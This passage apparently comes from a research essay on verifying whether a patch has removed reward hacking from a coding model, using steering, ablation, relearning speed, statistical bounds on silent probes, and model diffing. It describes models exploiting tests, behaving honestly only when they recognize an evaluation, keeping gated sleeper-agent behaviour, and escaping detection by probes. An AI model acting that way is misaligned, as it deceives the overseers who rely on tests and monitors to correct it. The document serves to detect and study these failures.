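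To check for rotation, the researcher can recompute the direction in the post-patch checkpoint from the same inputs and measure its angle to the old one. She can also test whether the two directions have the same effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a version of this test to validate their crosscoder. They took a steering vector from one model, found the shared latents it most resembled, and built a translated vector from the other model's decoder directions for those latents, which they could then use to steer the other model. If steering with the old direction makes the pre-patch checkpoint cheat, and steering with its translation makes the post-patch checkpoint cheat, the feature has probably rotated rather than disappeared. The test can't rule out that the patch erased the feature and a different one with the same effect replaced it, but this hardly matters to a developer who wants to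 know whether the model can still cheat.

### Steering and ablation

A feature can predict a behavior without causing it. Gupta and colleagues point to evidence that the best direction for predicting a behavior often differs from the best direction for producing it, so claims about causes need interventions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), the example they follow, reports that removing one direction from several open-weight models stopped them from refusing harmful requests and left their general capabilities close to normal.

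A researcher testing an exploit feature should try both steering and ablation in both checkpoints. She should steer on an ordinary coding task. If the model then cheats, the feature's direction is enough to produce cheating. She should ablate on a task where the model normally cheats. If the cheating stops and the model still does ordinary programming as well as before, it was relying on that direction to cheat.

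Steering is the weaker test of a patch. If adding the direction makes the post-patch checkpoint cheat, the later layers can still turn that signal into an exploit, but the checkpoint may never produce the signal by itself. The never-hacked checkpoint might respond the same way, because the direction could represent "redefine ==" in any model that can program. If it does, the steering result is evidence of what the direction represents, not of whether the patch worked. If steering fails, the feature may still be a good detector.

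Ablation comes closer to answering the question, but it can only reduce cheating that still occurs. In a patched context, the post-patch checkpoint writes honest code with or without the feature. The researcher therefore needs a context in which the exploit still works, and finding one already shows that the patch was incomplete. Ablation can then show whether this feature drives the remaining cheating. A null result is ambiguous, because the model may represent the exploit in several ways and rely on another of them. Beigi and colleagues reduced hacking by 26 points through ablation, which shows that the method can work on a reward hacker, but their model was still hacking when they ablated it.

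### Speed of relearning

Retraining the model on the leaky tests is a way to check whether the disposition to cheat survived, even if the right feature has not been found. If it survived, cheating should return sooner than it appears in a fresh model that never cheated. The 22-step rebound described earlier lacked this comparison.

Even with that comparison, a faster return has at least two other explanations. One is that the patched model may be better at programming in general and learn any exploit sooner. To test this, the researcher can train both models on an exploit that neither has seen. If the patched model is seven times faster on both the old exploit and the new one, the advantage is general. If it is seven times faster only on the old one, something specific to that exploit remains, but it could still be knowledge, which is the second explanation.

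The other explanation is the head start that the patched model gets from its remaining cheats. Suppose training samples eight answers to each problem, and the patched model still cheats in 3 percent of its answers, as Beigi and colleagues' model did. The chance that a group of eight contains at least one cheat is

1 − 0.97⁸ = 22 percent

*Steering RL Training* found that a fresh model cheats in 0.09 percent of its answers before training. At that rate, the chance that training can reinforce a cheat is 0.7 percent. The patched model gives training about thirty times as many opportunities to do so, which could produce a fast rebound by itself.

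The exploit may return slowly during retraining even if the patch left it intact, because the patch may have created a strong tendency to solve problems honestly that retraining must first overcome. The researcher has to record the activations before retraining starts and during its first few steps, because retraining may rebuild the feature, and inspecting the retrained model would then not reveal what the patched one contained.

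### What silence rules out

Now suppose the feature stays silent. The researcher runs the post-patch checkpoint on 300 eliciting inputs, and the feature never rises above a threshold that she fixed in advance. If it would fire on a fraction p of such inputs, the chance of seeing no firing in 300 independent draws is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, she sets the chance to 5 percent:

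(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

So with 95 percent confidence, the rate is below about 1 percent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, which gives a shortcut for n inputs known as the rule of three:

upper bound ≈ 3 / n

| Inputs without a firing | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

A bound of 1 percent is not very reassuring. If a coding model performs 100,000 similar tasks a day, 300 silent probes are consistent with it using the exploit up to 1,000 times a day.

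The 300 inputs must also be independent of one another. If the researcher wrote 30 tasks and made ten light rewordings of each, and the rewordings always behave alike, then n is 30 and the bound is 10 percent. Inputs on which the feature was silent in the pre-patch checkpoint don't count toward n either. If the feature fired on only 180 of the 300, then n is 180, and the bound is about 1.7 percent and applies only to inputs like those 180.

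The most important limit is that the bound covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the probes. Suppose 5 percent of the model's real work consists of billing scripts, and none of the 300 probes was a billing script. The feature could fire on every one of them. The overall rate could then be as high as

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 6 percent

Adding another 3,000 contest problems would tighten the first term and leave the second exactly where it was.

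Real models do change this much between contexts. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested models with tool access on chains of tasks of different lengths. Reward hacking was rare in chains of one or two steps, increased moderately up to four, and rose sharply at five. A developer who had tested only short chains would have had a bound that was correct for those chains but badly misleading for the longer work that agents do.

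*Telling FIBS* (2026) found a similar change inside a model. Its researchers trained a probe to detect when a model falsely denied having a hidden goal. In conversations with enterprise users, the probe caught 94 percent of the false denials while flagging 2 percent of honest ones. With free-tier users, it caught only 2 percent, no more than its false alarm rate. The researchers concluded that the probe was probably working correctly, because the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal in the free-tier context. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior, the probe's score for separating false denials from honest ones rose from 75 to 93 out of 100, where 50 is chance. Even if the probe's silence was accurate in the original free-tier conversations, it was a poor guide to the model in other contexts.

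Whether the feature stays silent can also depend on who wrote the text. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) tested a probe on two models, one of them a "fanatic" that generates rationalizations for what it does. The probe caught both models every time on text that someone else had written. On their own text, it never caught the fanatic, though it still caught the other model every time. Giving both checkpoints identical transcripts is still the right way to isolate a change in the model, but if the feature stays silent, a researcher should also look at what each checkpoint does on its own code.

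### Models that recognize a test

The rule of three assumes that a model treats a probe like real work, but a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, misbehaved in honeypot tests only after Anthropic suppressed the directions associated with recognizing tests. If a patched model never cheats when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 240 of 300 probes, only the other 60 are informative. The upper bound on its cheating rate for inputs it takes to be real is then 5 percent, not 1 percent.

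The researcher can't find those 240 just by searching the model's reasoning for remarks about tests. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, about a third of the understanding of exploits that the model showed under direct questioning was missing from its written reasoning, and a model may likewise recognize a test without mentioning it. The researcher could also make the opposite mistake and assume that a model recognized a test when it didn't. Gupta and colleagues argue that "the model recognized it was being evaluated" is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence, since a model can stay honest in a test for many reasons.

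A patch could plausibly make an exploit depend on whether the model recognizes a test. The patch rewards honesty on inputs that developers built to catch cheating, so the model could use whatever those inputs have in common as a cue. Beigi and colleagues cite earlier work on sleeper agents in which safety training made a model better at recognizing when to misbehave without removing its ability to do so.

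Suppressing the directions for test recognition is the natural check, but it can mislead when the model is a reward hacker. An exploit such as the always-equal object depends on the model noticing that tests will grade its code. An intervention that makes the model ignore tests in general could therefore disable the exploit and make it look as though the patch had removed it. The researcher needs to suppress the model's sense that the scenario is staged without suppressing its knowledge that a pytest file is present. She can check whether she has done so by applying the same suppression to the pre-patch checkpoint. If that checkpoint still cheats, the exploit remains usable under suppression, and continued honesty from the post-patch checkpoint becomes informative.

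### What the internals add to counting cheats

Every check so far relies on inputs that let the model cheat. A developer who has such inputs could run the code and count the cheats, so she needs a reason to look at features as well.

Comparing models' outputs directly can work about as well as comparing their features. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two automatic ways to describe how a pair of models differ, using both models' answers to 1,000 real chat prompts. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and the program groups similar ones and summarizes each group. The other method passes the answers through a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that fire more often on one model's answers. On 500 new prompts, the two methods' descriptions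 were about equally accurate, and the simpler method usually described behavior at a more useful level. When the methods compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler one identified more use of tables to organize information, while the autoencoder method identified more pipe and hyphen characters.

The result shows that sparse features do not automatically outperform a language model that reads the same text. It is not evidence against looking inside the two models being compared, because neither method did so. The autoencoder analyzed a third model as it read their finished answers.

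Both methods also missed a behavior planted in one model, which had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that it did so when someone asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 chat prompts were well suited to revealing the assumption. Even when each model answered those prompts 200 times, the assumption appeared in under 7 percent of answers, with no significant difference from the original model. They suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this. Whether it would have done so depends on whether the model represented the user as a woman without mentioning it, or formed the assumption only when a question made gender relevant.

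Once the developer has counterfactual contexts in which the gate is open, counting cheats there and in patched contexts is enough to show whether the patch removed the exploit, gated it or failed. Counting is also more reliable for code than for many other behaviors, because passing an impossible test is a cheat no matter who judges it. When Gupta and colleagues rescored identical answers for misalignment, changing the judge model and the treatment of borderline scores moved the rate from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

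Activations add the most information when the developer has not found the cue that opens the gate. The model then writes honest code on every input she tries, which is consistent with the exploit having been either removed or gated. If the gate is downstream of the exploit feature, the feature still fires in patched contexts while the model writes honest code, and she can detect this only by examining the activations. If the gate is upstream, the feature does not fire, and she learns no more from the activations than from the code.

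Recognition alone would also make the feature fire while the model writes honest code. The feature comparison therefore has its greatest advantage over counting cheats where its positive result is hardest to interpret. To show that the patch is suppressing an exploit that is still there, the developer would have to find the suppressing signal, remove it and see the cheating return, and confirm that the same intervention does not make the never-hacked checkpoint cheat.
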